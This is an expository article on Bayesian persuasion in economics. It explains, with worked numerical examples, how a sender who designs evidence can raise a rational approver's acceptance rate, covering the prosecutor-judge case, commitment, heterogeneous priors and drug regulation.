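# Bayesian persuasion of an accept-or-reject decision-maker

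## What it means to persuade an approver without lying

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about how one person can change another's decision by choosing what evidence she sees. The decision-maker is rational, knows that the evidence comes from someone with a stake in the outcome, and is never told anything false. Often her decision is a yes or no, as when a judge convicts or acquits, a drug regulator approves or rejects a medicine, or a manager signs off on a piece of work or sends it back. The person who controls the evidence wants a yes whatever the truth is. The question is whether he can raise the approval rate even though she understands what he is doing.

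A persuader who always wants approval can often win over an approver without lying, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the article that gave the field its name. This is surprising because the approver seems to have no reason to listen to someone who always wants the same answer. The political scientist Little (2023) calls this the central puzzle of the subject in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a prosecutor who must report everything he finds gets convictions in 60 percent of cases from a judge who knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty.

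### Prior, signal and posterior

Suppose a firm files 100 applications with a licensing office. 40 are sound and 60 are flawed, but nobody can tell which is which by looking. The firm is the *sender*, which controls the evidence and wants approval. The official who accepts or rejects each application is the *receiver*, or approver. Whether an application is sound or flawed is the *state*, the unknown fact on which the right decision depends. Before any evidence comes in, each application has a 40 percent chance of being sound. Both sides know this probability, which is called the *prior*, p.

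Now the firm puts every application through a test. Of the 40 sound applications 38 pass, and so do 12 of the 60 flawed ones. Economists call such a test a *signal* or an *experiment*, and they describe it by the chance of each result in each state: here a 95 percent chance of a pass if the application is sound and a 20 percent chance if it is flawed. The official knows these figures. Fifty applications have passed, 38 of them sound, so on seeing a pass she should put the chance of soundness at 38 in 50, or 76 percent. Fifty have failed, 2 of them sound, so after a fail the chance is 4 percent. These revised probabilities are the *posteriors*. Bayes' rule is the same count written in probabilities:

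P(sound | pass) = (0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76

Half the applications lead to a belief of 76 percent and half to a belief of 4 percent, so the average belief is 40 percent, the same as the prior. The average equals the prior for every test. Little's intuition is that if the official expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Because of this requirement, which economists call *Bayes plausibility*, no sender can make a rational approver more optimistic on average.

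Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the posteriors have to meet only one requirement, which is that they average out to the prior. A sender who can run any test he likes can therefore produce any spread of posteriors with that average.

### The acceptance threshold

How sure must the official be before she says yes? Take rejection as the zero point. Approving a sound application leaves her better off than rejecting it, by an amount G. Approving a flawed one, a *false approval*, leaves her worse off than rejecting it, by an amount L. If she believes with probability μ that the application is sound, approval is worth μG − (1 − μ)L to her on average, and she accepts when this is at least zero. Collecting the terms in μ gives μ(G + L) ≥ L, so she accepts when μ reaches

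t = L / (G + L).

This is the *acceptance threshold*, and it depends only on the ratio of L to G. If a false approval hurts as much as a right one helps, t is one half, as it is for Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. If a false approval hurts three times as much as a right one helps, t is three quarters. When her belief is exactly t, the approver is indifferent, and the usual convention is that she says yes.

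Medicine uses the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes the original version, by Pauker and Kassirer, as a search for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Multiplying the top and bottom by H gives H/(B + H), which is L/(G + L) with G in place of B and L in place of H. By analogy with B, G is the whole difference to the approver between approving and rejecting a sound application, so an approver who strongly wants to avoid rejecting sound applications has a large G and a low threshold.

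The threshold t limits the share of an official's approvals that are false, but does not determine it. If her threshold is three quarters, she accepts nothing that is less than 75 percent likely to be sound, so over many cases at most a quarter of her approvals are false. The actual share can be anywhere from zero to a quarter, depending on the tests behind the applications, which the firm chooses.

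### Why a yes-or-no choice matters

Suppose the licensing official approves an application only if she thinks it has at least a 75 percent chance of being sound. Without evidence, she gives each of the 100 applications a 40 percent chance and rejects them all. With a perfect test, she would approve the 40 sound ones. With the firm's test, she approves the 50 that pass, because each has a 76 percent chance of being sound, just above her threshold. The firm gets ten more approvals than it would with a perfect test, without lying.

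The firm gains because the official's belief can take any value between 0 and 100 percent, while her action has only two values and switches from one to the other at t. *Rational decision making in medicine* likewise describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which lies on a continuum, and a decision to act or not to act. Once her belief reaches t, raising it further gains the firm nothing. Suppose the firm replaced its test with one that passes the same 38 sound applications and no flawed ones. A pass would then make the official certain, but she would still grant only one approval per application, as she does at 76 percent, so the firm would get 38 approvals instead of 50. Lowering a belief that is already below t does the firm no harm either. Under the original test, a fail lowers her belief that an application is sound from 40 percent to 4 percent, but she would have rejected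 it at 40 percent anyway.

An official might instead respond by degrees, say by funding each application in proportion to her belief that it is sound. Under the firm's test, she gives 76 percent of full funding to fifty applications and 4 percent to the other fifty, the equivalent of 40 full grants. A perfect test would also yield 40, and so would no test. In Little's general treatment of this case, when the action rises in proportion to belief and the sender values each increment equally, Bayes plausibility means that any gain from raising some beliefs is offset by an equal loss from lowering others. A sender with diminishing returns to approval would prefer to send no information.

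A yes-or-no choice does not guarantee the sender a gain. If the prior is already above t, the official approves everything by default, and a test can only hurt the firm's chances. Under Kamenica and Gentzkow's condition, the sender benefits if the receiver would not take the sender's preferred action by default and her action would stay the same for beliefs slightly above or below the prior. An approver with two options who currently leans towards no almost automatically meets this condition.

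The official is right to approve the passes, given what she knows. If G is 1 and L is 3, the threshold is three quarters, and her 50 approvals bring her 38 in gains and 36 in losses, which leaves her 2 ahead of rejecting everything. A perfect test would have brought her 40. The design of the test removes nearly all the value of the information to her, and she cannot recover it by acting rationally, because the test is over by the time she sees a pass and her best response is then to approve. She could do better if she could commit beforehand to a stricter rule, such as rejecting any application less than 95 percent likely to be good, and be believed. Economists call this *receiver commitment*, and it requires her to reject some applications that she would prefer to accept once she sees the test results.

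### Three kinds of communication

This assumes that the firm commits to its test in advance and that the official sees the result unaltered. Other assumptions about what a sender can do lead to very different answers, and economists had studied two of these assumptions long before 2011.

The weakest position for a sender is *cheap talk*, in which he can say anything, true or false, without a direct penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows the state and a receiver who acts on what he tells her. In equilibrium, he divides the possible states into ranges and reports only which range the true one falls in, such as "low" or "high". Under further assumptions, his message becomes more informative as their preferences become more alike.

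Little proves that no message can persuade the approver when the sender wants approval in every state. If some phrase moved the official to accept, the firm would attach it to all 100 applications, and a phrase attached to all 100 leaves her belief at 40 percent. Talk can work when the sender also cares somewhat about the approver being right. In Little's model, the sender gives weight b to getting a yes and weight 1 − b to the approver's payoff, and can report honestly as long as b is no more than one half.

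A second approach lets the sender leave things out but not lie. His statements are *verifiable messages*, true because somebody can check them or because the law punishes fraud. In Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), a jeweller with a one-ounce diamond may announce that it weighs at least half an ounce or keep quiet, since both count as truthful, but he may not announce that it weighs two ounces. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about his product, each of which he can report or conceal but not misreport.

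Grossman and Milgrom both found that such a sender cannot do well by showing the good data and withholding the rest, provided the buyer knows that he has the information. She reads silence as bad news, so he ends up disclosing everything, an argument economists call *unravelling*. Milgrom describes her attitude as "extreme skepticism", a precise rule of inference under which vague or missing evidence means the worst case consistent with what the sender has shown.

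The third approach, used in the licensing example, is persuasion with *sender commitment*. The sender chooses a test before anyone knows its result, and the receiver knows which test he chose. The sender can neither distort nor withhold the result, and he need not know the state himself. He influences the receiver only through the test's design, for example by choosing which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order or how coarse to make a grading scale. The firm's commitment to its test limits the passes to 12 of the 60 flawed applications, and the official knows this. Under cheap talk, the firm would have reported a pass for all 60, so she could not have relied on a pass.

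Whether real senders can commit like this is the most disputed part of the theory. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to cases where something outside the sender's control holds him to his commitment. Medical journals require researchers to register a randomised trial before they enrol the first subject, and the American Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A software maker who offers a trial version lets the customer see the result herself. In a draft of *Optimal Information Disclosure*, Rayo and Segal (2009) rely on reputation. An advertising platform that overstated the relevance of its advertisements would gain clicks for a while but lose its users' trust.

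Little thinks the assumption is unrealistic for most conversations between people, and he doubts that models built on it explain much about election campaigns, partisan media or lobbying. He concedes that a small chance of cheating changes little, because the sender can compensate by choosing a slightly more accurate test.

Two results in Kamenica and Gentzkow weaken the objection further. First, even if the sender sees the test result privately and can conceal it, the possible outcomes are the same as under full commitment, provided that the receiver knows which test he ran and he can make only verifiable statements. Second, a sender with commitment gains at least as much as he would from any other form of communication with the same receiver. An approver who doesn't know how far her sender can bind himself can therefore still use the commitment model as an upper bound on how much he gains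 from controlling the evidence.

### Where the theory came from

The mathematics comes from Cold War research on disarmament. From 1965 to 1968, three game theorists, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns, studied gradual disarmament under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Neither side in such negotiations knew what an agreement would be worth to it, because neither knew the other's arsenal. The reports circulated among a few game theorists for decades before MIT Press published them as Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995).

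In the simplest of their models, two players repeat the same game many times, and only one of them knows which game it is. Each time the informed player uses his knowledge, he reveals some of it. In *Reviews and Comments*, Sorin highlights the "splitting lemma", which shows that the informed player can steer his opponent's beliefs along any path that respects the averaging rule. His opening moves don't affect his long-run average payoff, so they serve only as a signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow's problem has the same mathematical form.

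*A Theory of Influence* (Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo, 2005), an earlier version of "Influence Through Ignorance" (*RAND Journal of Economics*, 2007), describes a leader who can gather evidence free of charge but must share each piece immediately. He controls only when to stop. The chair of a hiring committee is in this position when she decides whether to ask for another reference letter or call the vote. Nobody can hold her silence against her, because she knows exactly what the others know.

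USC's press release *Too Much Information?* (2008) applies the idea to a drug company that must publish all its findings and decides against a follow-up trial once the early ones show no apparent problems. Brocas advised such a company to supply enough evidence to reach the level of confidence it needs and "stop once you reach that level", since further evidence might lower that confidence.

*Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) studies a sender whose prospects differ in both their profit to him and their relevance to a receiver, who accepts or rejects each one. A search engine with advertisements to show is one such sender. The sender usually does best by giving the same signal to a relevant prospect that earns him little, the "bait", and a less relevant one that earns him more, the "switch". The receiver accepts both because their average relevance is high enough, much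 as the licensing official accepts 12 flawed applications along with 38 sound ones.

A year later, Kamenica and Gentzkow offered a more general model. Brocas and Carrillo had allowed two states and a stream of identical yes-or-no signals, and Rayo and Segal had made specific assumptions about preferences and the receiver's outside option. The 2011 article covers any finite set of states, any test and a very wide range of preferences, and it gives a method for finding the sender's best test. The name "Bayesian persuasion" has since caused some confusion because, as Little complains, the receivers in cheap talk and disclosure models are just as Bayesian. The sender's commitment distinguishes Bayesian persuasion from those models.

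## The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow open their article with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Conviction corresponds to approval, so the "good" state, in which approval is right, is guilt. Before any investigation, both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge's acceptance threshold is 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation and must report its full outcome.

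### The best investigation

If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent, and clears the other 40. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt for each of them is 0.5, just enough for her to convict. A cleared defendant is certainly innocent, so she acquits.

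| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The judge is right 70 percent of the time with or without the prosecutor's evidence, so she gains nothing from it. With the evidence, she convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones. Both errors reduce her payoff equally, so she has no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

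Most people would say that convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. A judge who agrees has a threshold above 0.5, and the prosecutor's best investigation depends on that threshold.

### Other priors and thresholds

Take any prior p below the threshold t. The sender's best test passes every good case and as many bad ones as the approver will tolerate. If a bad case passes with probability x, her posterior after a pass is p / (p + (1 − p)x). This has to be at least t. Setting it equal to t and solving for x gives

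x = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)).

The approval rate is the share of good cases plus the share of bad cases that pass:

p + (1 − p)x = p + p(1 − t)/t = p/t.

The prosecutor can get a conviction in at most 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent, of cases. The licensing official had a prior of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.75, so the firm could get approval in at most 0.4/0.75, or 53.3 percent, of cases. The firm's test got 50 approvals in 100, so it could have done slightly better.

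No test can raise the probability of approval above p/t. Suppose the approver says yes with probability a. She does so only when her posterior is at least t, so those posteriors contribute at least a × t to the average posterior. The others contribute at least zero. Since the average must equal the prior, p, a × t is at most p, and a is at most p/t.

A higher threshold forces the sender to run a more accurate test. Suppose the judge considers convicting an innocent defendant nine times as bad as convicting a guilty one is good. Her threshold is then 0.9, and the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates about 5 percent of the innocent instead of 43 percent. He gets 33 convictions per 100 defendants, of which 3 are wrongful. At a threshold of 0.99, he gets 30.3 convictions, and his investigation is almost perfect.

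Even so, the judge with the threshold of 0.9 gains nothing by her own standards. When her posterior is exactly 0.9, she values convicting and acquitting equally, and she would have acquitted the cleared defendants anyway. Her high threshold protects innocent defendants, but to benefit from the evidence she would have to commit to a stricter threshold than her values call for.

The prior matters as much as the threshold. When t is one half, each extra percentage point of prior probability gets the sender two more approvals per hundred cases. If 49 percent of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could get convictions in 98 percent of cases, and his investigation would clear only 2 of the 51 innocent defendants in every hundred. So when an approver is already close to saying yes, a test designed by the sender screens out very few bad cases.

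### From beliefs to tests

The prosecutor can find his best investigation by first choosing the posteriors he wants the judge to have, subject to Bayes plausibility, and then working out a test that produces them. He doesn't need to consider witnesses or forensics to do this. Here he wants a posterior of 0.5 as often as possible and 0 the rest of the time. The posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, so he can produce the posterior of 0.5 in 60 percent of cases.

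Kamenica and Gentzkow give a formula for the second step. The chance of a result in a given state is the posterior probability of that state after the result, times the overall chance of the result, divided by the prior probability of the state. For an incriminating result, this comes to

- 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty;
- 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 if the defendant is innocent.

The formula works for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, so Bayes plausibility is the only restriction on the posteriors a sender can induce.

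Investigations have many possible results, such as a partial fingerprint, a shaky alibi or a confident witness, but the prosecutor loses nothing by reducing them to two. Suppose five results would each lead the judge to convict. If he replaces all five with the single report "convict", she learns less but still convicts, because any of the five would have been enough. The same goes for the results that lead to acquittal. Therefore, whatever a sender can achieve with some test, he can also achieve with one that only recommends an action, and the receiver will follow the recommendation. For an approver with two options, this means a pass-or-fail test is always enough. The general result is part of Proposition 1 in the article and closely resembles the "revelation principle", a standard result in the theory of designing rules and contracts.

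The best test also has a geometric description. The graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt is a step, at height 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and height 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. With no evidence, the judge's belief is 0.3, so the prosecutor's payoff is 0.

A test with two results moves the judge to one of two points on this graph, on either side of 0.3. The prosecutor's average payoff is the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining those points, because Bayes plausibility fixes how often each point occurs. He wants the line that is highest at 0.3. It runs from the bottom left corner of the graph to the edge of the step, where the belief is 0.5 and the payoff is 1, and gives him an average payoff of 0.6.

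Repeating this for every prior traces out the *concave closure* of the graph, the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. For the prosecutor, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. For a general threshold t, its height at a prior p below t is p/t, the approval rate found above. Aumann and Maschler used the same construction in their work on repeated games, under the name "concavification".

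### The marks of a best test

The judge is certain the defendant is innocent when she acquits, but is indifferent between convicting and acquitting when she convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features carry over to a wide range of persuasion problems.

Their Proposition 4 shows that if the sender's best test ever leads the receiver to the action he likes least in every state, such as rejection, she is certain that action is right. Otherwise some rejected cases would be good ones, and the sender could move them into the "accept" group. That would bring him more approvals and make the receiver more willing to accept.

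Proposition 5 implies that when the judge convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she strictly preferred to convict on an incriminating result, the prosecutor could incriminate a slightly larger share of innocent defendants without changing her verdict, so he continues until she is indifferent. The general version excludes the rare case where the sender does not care which of two actions the receiver takes.

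The firm's test in the licensing example had neither feature. It failed 2 of the 40 sound applications, and a pass made the official 76 percent confident that an application was sound, when 75 percent would have been enough for approval. Together, these explain why the firm got 3.3 fewer approvals per hundred applications than it could have.

The same pattern appears when the state varies by degree. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a consumer who would not buy a product without learning more about how well it suits her. The firm decides what she can learn from a trial. Its best trial convinces some consumers that the product is not for them and leaves the rest only just willing to buy. A car salesman might tell certain customers not to buy a model, since this makes the others more willing to pay. The buyers are no better off than if they had not bought, just as the judge is no better off than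 if she had acquitted everyone.

An incriminating result leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so the prosecutor's best strategy is sensitive to anything else she can learn. Even a little extra information would help her, because it could settle which verdict is better. The prosecutor then has to plan for either verdict, and his best test may no longer leave her indifferent. A defence that runs its own tests has a similar effect.

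### When persuasion pays

By Proposition 2, a sender can benefit from persuasion only if there is some belief that, if he held it privately, he would rather share with the receiver than let her act on the prior. If there is such a belief, and a small change in the receiver's belief would not change what she does, he can always benefit.

The judge's case shows why these two conditions are enough. At a prior of 0.3 she acquits, and she would still acquit at 0.29. The prosecutor can run a weak test that usually lowers her belief to 0.29 and occasionally raises it to 0.5, where she convicts. Her average belief must stay at 0.3, so the higher belief occurs about 5 percent of the time. He gains those convictions and loses nothing in the other cases. When the receiver has a finite number of options, the second condition holds at almost every prior.

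The best study can be different when the decision is not yes-or-no. In another example from the article, a lobbying group funds a study to influence a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a continuous scale. The group's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best one and a fixed position of its own. It should fund a fully revealing study if it puts more than half the weight on the socially best policy, and no study if it puts less than half. A partly revealing study is never the group's unique best choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast this with the common finding that industry-funded studies favour the industry more than independent ones do. To explain the difference, they suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, the funders may be unable to commit to honest reporting, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example. The payoffs do differ when a regulator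 can only approve or reject, because the industry can then gain from a test that lets some bad cases through while still meeting the regulator's threshold for approval.

### What commitment demands

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) treats a publicly known test, full disclosure and honest results as three separate parts of the commitment assumption. A prosecutor who meets all three conditions could still be tempted to keep investigating after a disappointing result.

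Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that a sender who has run his best test never wants more information. After an incriminating result the prosecutor already has his conviction, and after a clearing result the judge is certain of innocence, so no further evidence can change her mind. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who announces one test and may then secretly run others and show only the results he likes. They find that the prosecutor can still win a conviction 60 percent of the time in some equilibrium, however many extra tests the judge thinks he might be able to run. The argument depends on the judge having only two options. If a receiver takes a middling action when moderately confident and one the sender prefers when very confident, the sender has a reason to keep looking, and the receiver's suspicion can reduce his gain.

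Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, compare three situations to show how much commitment helps the prosecutor. Under cheap talk, the judge ignores him and he gets no convictions. If he can commit, but only to tests that always give the same result in the same state, he does best by revealing the truth and convicts 30 percent of defendants. If he can commit to any test, he convicts 60 percent. Half of these convictions therefore depend on a test that can give different results for innocent defendants, incriminating three in seven of them and clearing the rest.

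Kamenica and Lin generalise this link between commitment and randomness by proving that, outside exceptional cases, a sender benefits from being able to commit if and only if he benefits from randomising. Suppose that his best plan involves no randomness, so he always sends the same message in a given state. In each state he must then like the resulting action at least as much as any other action that his messages bring about. Otherwise he could do better by sometimes sending a different message in that state, and the receiver would still follow his recommendations. He therefore has no reason to lie, and the receiver can believe him without any commitment. The prosecutor does have a reason to lie, because he would like to say "guilty" about every defendant whom his investigation clears.

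They also calculate that, when the receiver has two options, commitment is worthless for at least a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences, and that this share approaches a quarter as the number of states grows. The calculation treats all preferences as equally likely, so the share is not an estimate of how often commitment matters in practice. Commitment is always valuable to a sender who wants approval in every state and faces a receiver who rejects by default.

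### Where commitment is plausible

Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption is a reasonable approximation in other settings besides prosecutions, registered medical trials and trial versions of software. A sender who cannot avoid learning the facts may fix a rule for reporting them, as when a school adopts a coarse grading policy or a rating agency chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals. Organisations often decide in advance what information they will collect, for example for a performance review or a tenure decision. Tobacco companies commission studies from third parties, whose results others can check. At a soft drink maker's public taste test, the receiver tries the product herself.

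These settings require very different amounts of trust. The person who tastes the drink does not need to trust the maker. The tobacco example works only if suppressing or distorting a bad result would hurt the company, and the article says only that it might. The courtroom example depends on how well the disclosure rule works.

That rule comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (Douglas, 1963). Maryland had convicted Brady and a companion, Boblit, of murder in separate trials and sentenced both to death. Brady admitted taking part in the crime but said that Boblit had done the killing. Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing. The Supreme Court held that a prosecution violates due process when it suppresses evidence the accused has requested, if that evidence is favourable to the accused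 and material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecution acted in good faith. Brady won a new trial on his punishment only, because the Maryland court had found that nothing in the confession could have reduced his offence below first-degree murder.

The ruling is narrower than the duty in the model, where the prosecutor reports every result to the judge. It covers only material evidence, and the prosecution is usually the first to decide what is material. The prosecution must disclose this evidence to the defence, which then has to present it to the court.

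American law, like the model, largely leaves the choice of tests to the investigating side. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate a victim's clothing and to test semen samples. The U.S. Supreme Court found no violation of due process, because nobody had shown bad faith and the police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular tests. A prosecutor who must disclose his findings can therefore still influence what evidence is produced. He doesn't control all of it, though. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if an unexpected witness comes forward, *Brady* requires him to report this even when it hurts his case.

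Prosecutors and police do not always comply. The Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* describes a woman named Hemme, who was serving a life sentence for murder. At her 1985 trial, the state had concealed evidence about crimes that another man committed in the months before and after the killing. Michigan State University (2025) reports that official misconduct contributed to 71 percent of the exonerations that the National Registry of Exonerations recorded for 2024. This figure shows that a legal duty alone is weak evidence of commitment, but it does not measure how often prosecutors break the rule, because official misconduct includes much more than withheld evidence and exonerations are all cases that went wrong.

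Failures of this kind do not overturn the result that commitment gives the sender the most he can get from any communication. Approvals cannot exceed p/t however the evidence reaches the judge, provided she understands how the prosecutor's messages come about, including the chance that he is hiding or inventing something. Her posteriors then still average 0.3, and she convicts at most 60 percent of the time. This limit, like any other that assumes she is rational, fails if she misunderstands the process. A judge who mistakes a selective report for a complete one can convict on evidence that does not justify it.

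### Ties and small doubts

Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever she convicts. If she acquitted when indifferent, the prosecutor would get no convictions from that investigation.

The prosecutor can solve this problem while losing very few convictions when the judge chooses only between conviction and acquittal. If he incriminates 41 percent of the innocent instead of 43 percent, an incriminating result raises her belief to about 0.51. She then strictly prefers to convict, and he gets convictions in just under 59 percent of cases. He can get as close to 60 percent as he likes by reducing the gap between the 41 and 43 percent figures.

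*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows when this solution is available. In its counterexample, the prior probability of guilt is 0.25, and the judge can convict with either a life sentence or the death penalty, between which she is indifferent. The prosecutor values a life sentence at 1, an acquittal at 0 and a death sentence at −1. If the judge breaks ties in his favour, his best test gives him an average payoff of 0.5. If she breaks them against him, the same test gives him −0.5, and he would do better providing no information. Extra evidence of guilt cannot help, because it never makes her prefer one sentence to the other.

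With finitely many states and actions, how the receiver breaks ties does not matter if each action that is ever best for her is also the only best action at some belief. An ordinary yes-or-no approver meets this condition because she strictly prefers to accept when she is certain the state is good and to reject when she is certain it is bad.

The same condition makes persuasion robust to slightly imperfect commitment. Lipnowski and colleagues consider a sender who announces a test but may get a chance to secretly replace its result with any message he likes. As the probability of getting that chance goes to zero, his payoff in every equilibrium approaches the full-commitment payoff.

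The prosecutor can doctor some reports and still win convictions in 60 percent of cases. Suppose he can doctor one report in ten and always makes the doctored reports incriminating. They then incriminate 10 percent of innocent defendants. To keep the total at three in seven, the official investigation must incriminate only 36.5 percent of innocent defendants when he reports its result honestly. He can doctor up to three reports in seven this way, at which point the official investigation has to be perfect. If he doctors more, an incriminating report leaves the judge's belief in guilt below 0.5, and she never convicts.

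### When the two sides disagree beforehand

So far, the prosecutor and the judge have had the same prior. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) let them start with different ones. Each side knows the other's prior, and neither rules out any state. Both sides agree on the chance of each test result in each state.

Under these assumptions, the receiver's posterior follows directly from the sender's. With two states, the ratio between their odds stays the same unless the investigation's result proves guilt or innocence. If the prosecutor's odds of guilt are twice the judge's before the investigation, they are still twice hers afterwards. Disagreement therefore gives the sender no additional ways to move the receiver's beliefs, but it changes how likely he thinks each result is, and he can exploit that.

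In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new policy. The policy's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the more optimistic bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Without a study, his effort is 1.7. The politician expects that a pilot study revealing the true benefit would lower his effort to 1.1 on average. She does better with a study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5, and if it is not, his effort rises to 1.83. She gives the second result a 90 percent chance, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. With a common prior, she could not have expected to gain from any study, because his effort is proportional to the benefit he expects.

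Alonso and Câmara show that such opportunities exist for almost every pair of priors when there are at least three states and the receiver responds smoothly to her expectation. However, the gain depends on unusual tests like the politician's study, which groups the worst outcome with the best one. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) considers only tests in which a better result always points towards a better state. If a sender with the politician's preferences is limited to these tests, and the receiver is already more optimistic than the sender, the sender's best test reveals nothing.

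In the courtroom, with two states and two verdicts, the prosecutor chooses the same investigation whatever his own prior. He needs to bring the judge's posterior to 0.5, so he designs the investigation around her prior, and it incriminates three in seven innocent defendants. His own prior only affects how many convictions he expects. If he thinks half of all defendants are guilty, he expects to win 71 percent of cases, while the judge expects to convict in 60 percent.

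How the defendants fare depends on whose prior is closer to the truth, which Alonso and Câmara deliberately leave open. Suppose that only 10 in 100 defendants are guilty, but the judge believes that 30 are. The investigation incriminates those 10 and about 39 of the 90 innocent people. The judge convicts all 49, thinking that half of them are guilty, but about four in five are innocent. She is right in 61 percent of cases, and would have been right in 90 percent if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone. If half of all defendants were guilty, the same investigation would make her right in 79 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent without it. An approver who overestimates how many cases are good can therefore decide less accurately with evidence than without it, even when the evidence contains no false statement and she knows exactly how the sender produced it.

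## The drug company and the regulator

The judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, because she convicted as soon as her belief in guilt reached her threshold. A drug regulator has more power, because she can announce a standard of evidence before a company starts its trials and ask for more research if the results leave her in doubt. But trials cost money and delay the drug, so the company may give up if she asks for too much. Her gain from the research therefore depends on who sets the standard and whether she must keep to it. Suppose for now that every trial result is public.

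### The value of a binding standard

A hypothetical example in which trials cost nothing shows how valuable a binding standard can be. Of every 100 drugs companies develop, 30 work, and the regulator approves a drug if the probability that it works is at least 0.5. If she decides only after seeing the results, she is in the same position as the judge. She approves 60 drugs and makes the right decision on 70 of the 100.

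Now suppose the regulator commits in advance to approving only drugs that are at least 90 percent likely to work. By the p/t formula, the companies can then get at most one drug in three approved. Out of 100 drugs, that means 33.3 approvals, of which only 3.3 are false. She makes no other mistakes, so she is right 96.7 percent of the time.

The promise works only if the regulator cannot go back on it. Suppose a company ignores her standard and presents a trial that leaves her belief that the drug works at 0.6. Six in ten such drugs work, so she would rather approve than reject. A company that expects her to give in will design its trial for a belief of 0.5, as before. The regulator gains only if she holds out for a higher belief than her own values require. The judge with a threshold of 0.9 did not do this, because that threshold reflected her own values.

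If trials are free, the regulator should demand certainty, because the companies would still run them to get 30 approvals rather than none. But if an approval is worth $100 million to a company and any trial costs $40 million, the company will run a trial only if its chance of approval is at least 40 percent. Under a standard of 0.9 the chance is 33 percent, so the company runs no trials, and the regulator rejects every drug and is right 70 percent of the time. The highest standard at which the company will run a trial is 0.75, which gives it exactly a 40 percent chance of approval. The regulator then decides correctly on 90 drugs in 100.

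### Research with two standards

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study a company that buys evidence a little at a time, at a constant cost, and cannot design its trial. Everyone sees the results as they arrive. The evidence is noisy, but it tends to drift upwards if the drug is good and downwards if it is bad. Each side wants what it wanted before, but both also discount the future, valuing a payoff less the later it comes.

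The model adapts one that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's statistician both pays for the research and makes the decision. His best plan has two standards. He continues the research while his belief lies between them, gives up if it falls to the lower one, and approves if it rises to the upper one. Henry and Ottaviani split these roles, so the company does the research and the regulator decides on approval. The company always controls the lower standard, since nobody can make it keep paying for research, but who controls the upper standard depends on the rules.

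Bayes plausibility fixes the chance of approval once both standards are known. If the lower one is s, the upper one is S and the prior p lies between them, the belief ends at S with some probability a and at s otherwise. The average must equal the prior, so aS + (1 − a)s = p, which gives

a = (p − s) / (S − s).

Henry and Ottaviani compare three sets of rules. Under *informer authority* (the company is their "informer"), the company can ask for approval only once, and the regulator's decision is final. She approves if her belief has reached her ordinary threshold t, so the company stops its research at that moment. It gives up earlier if the results become so bad that the expected cost of continuing exceeds the expected gain.

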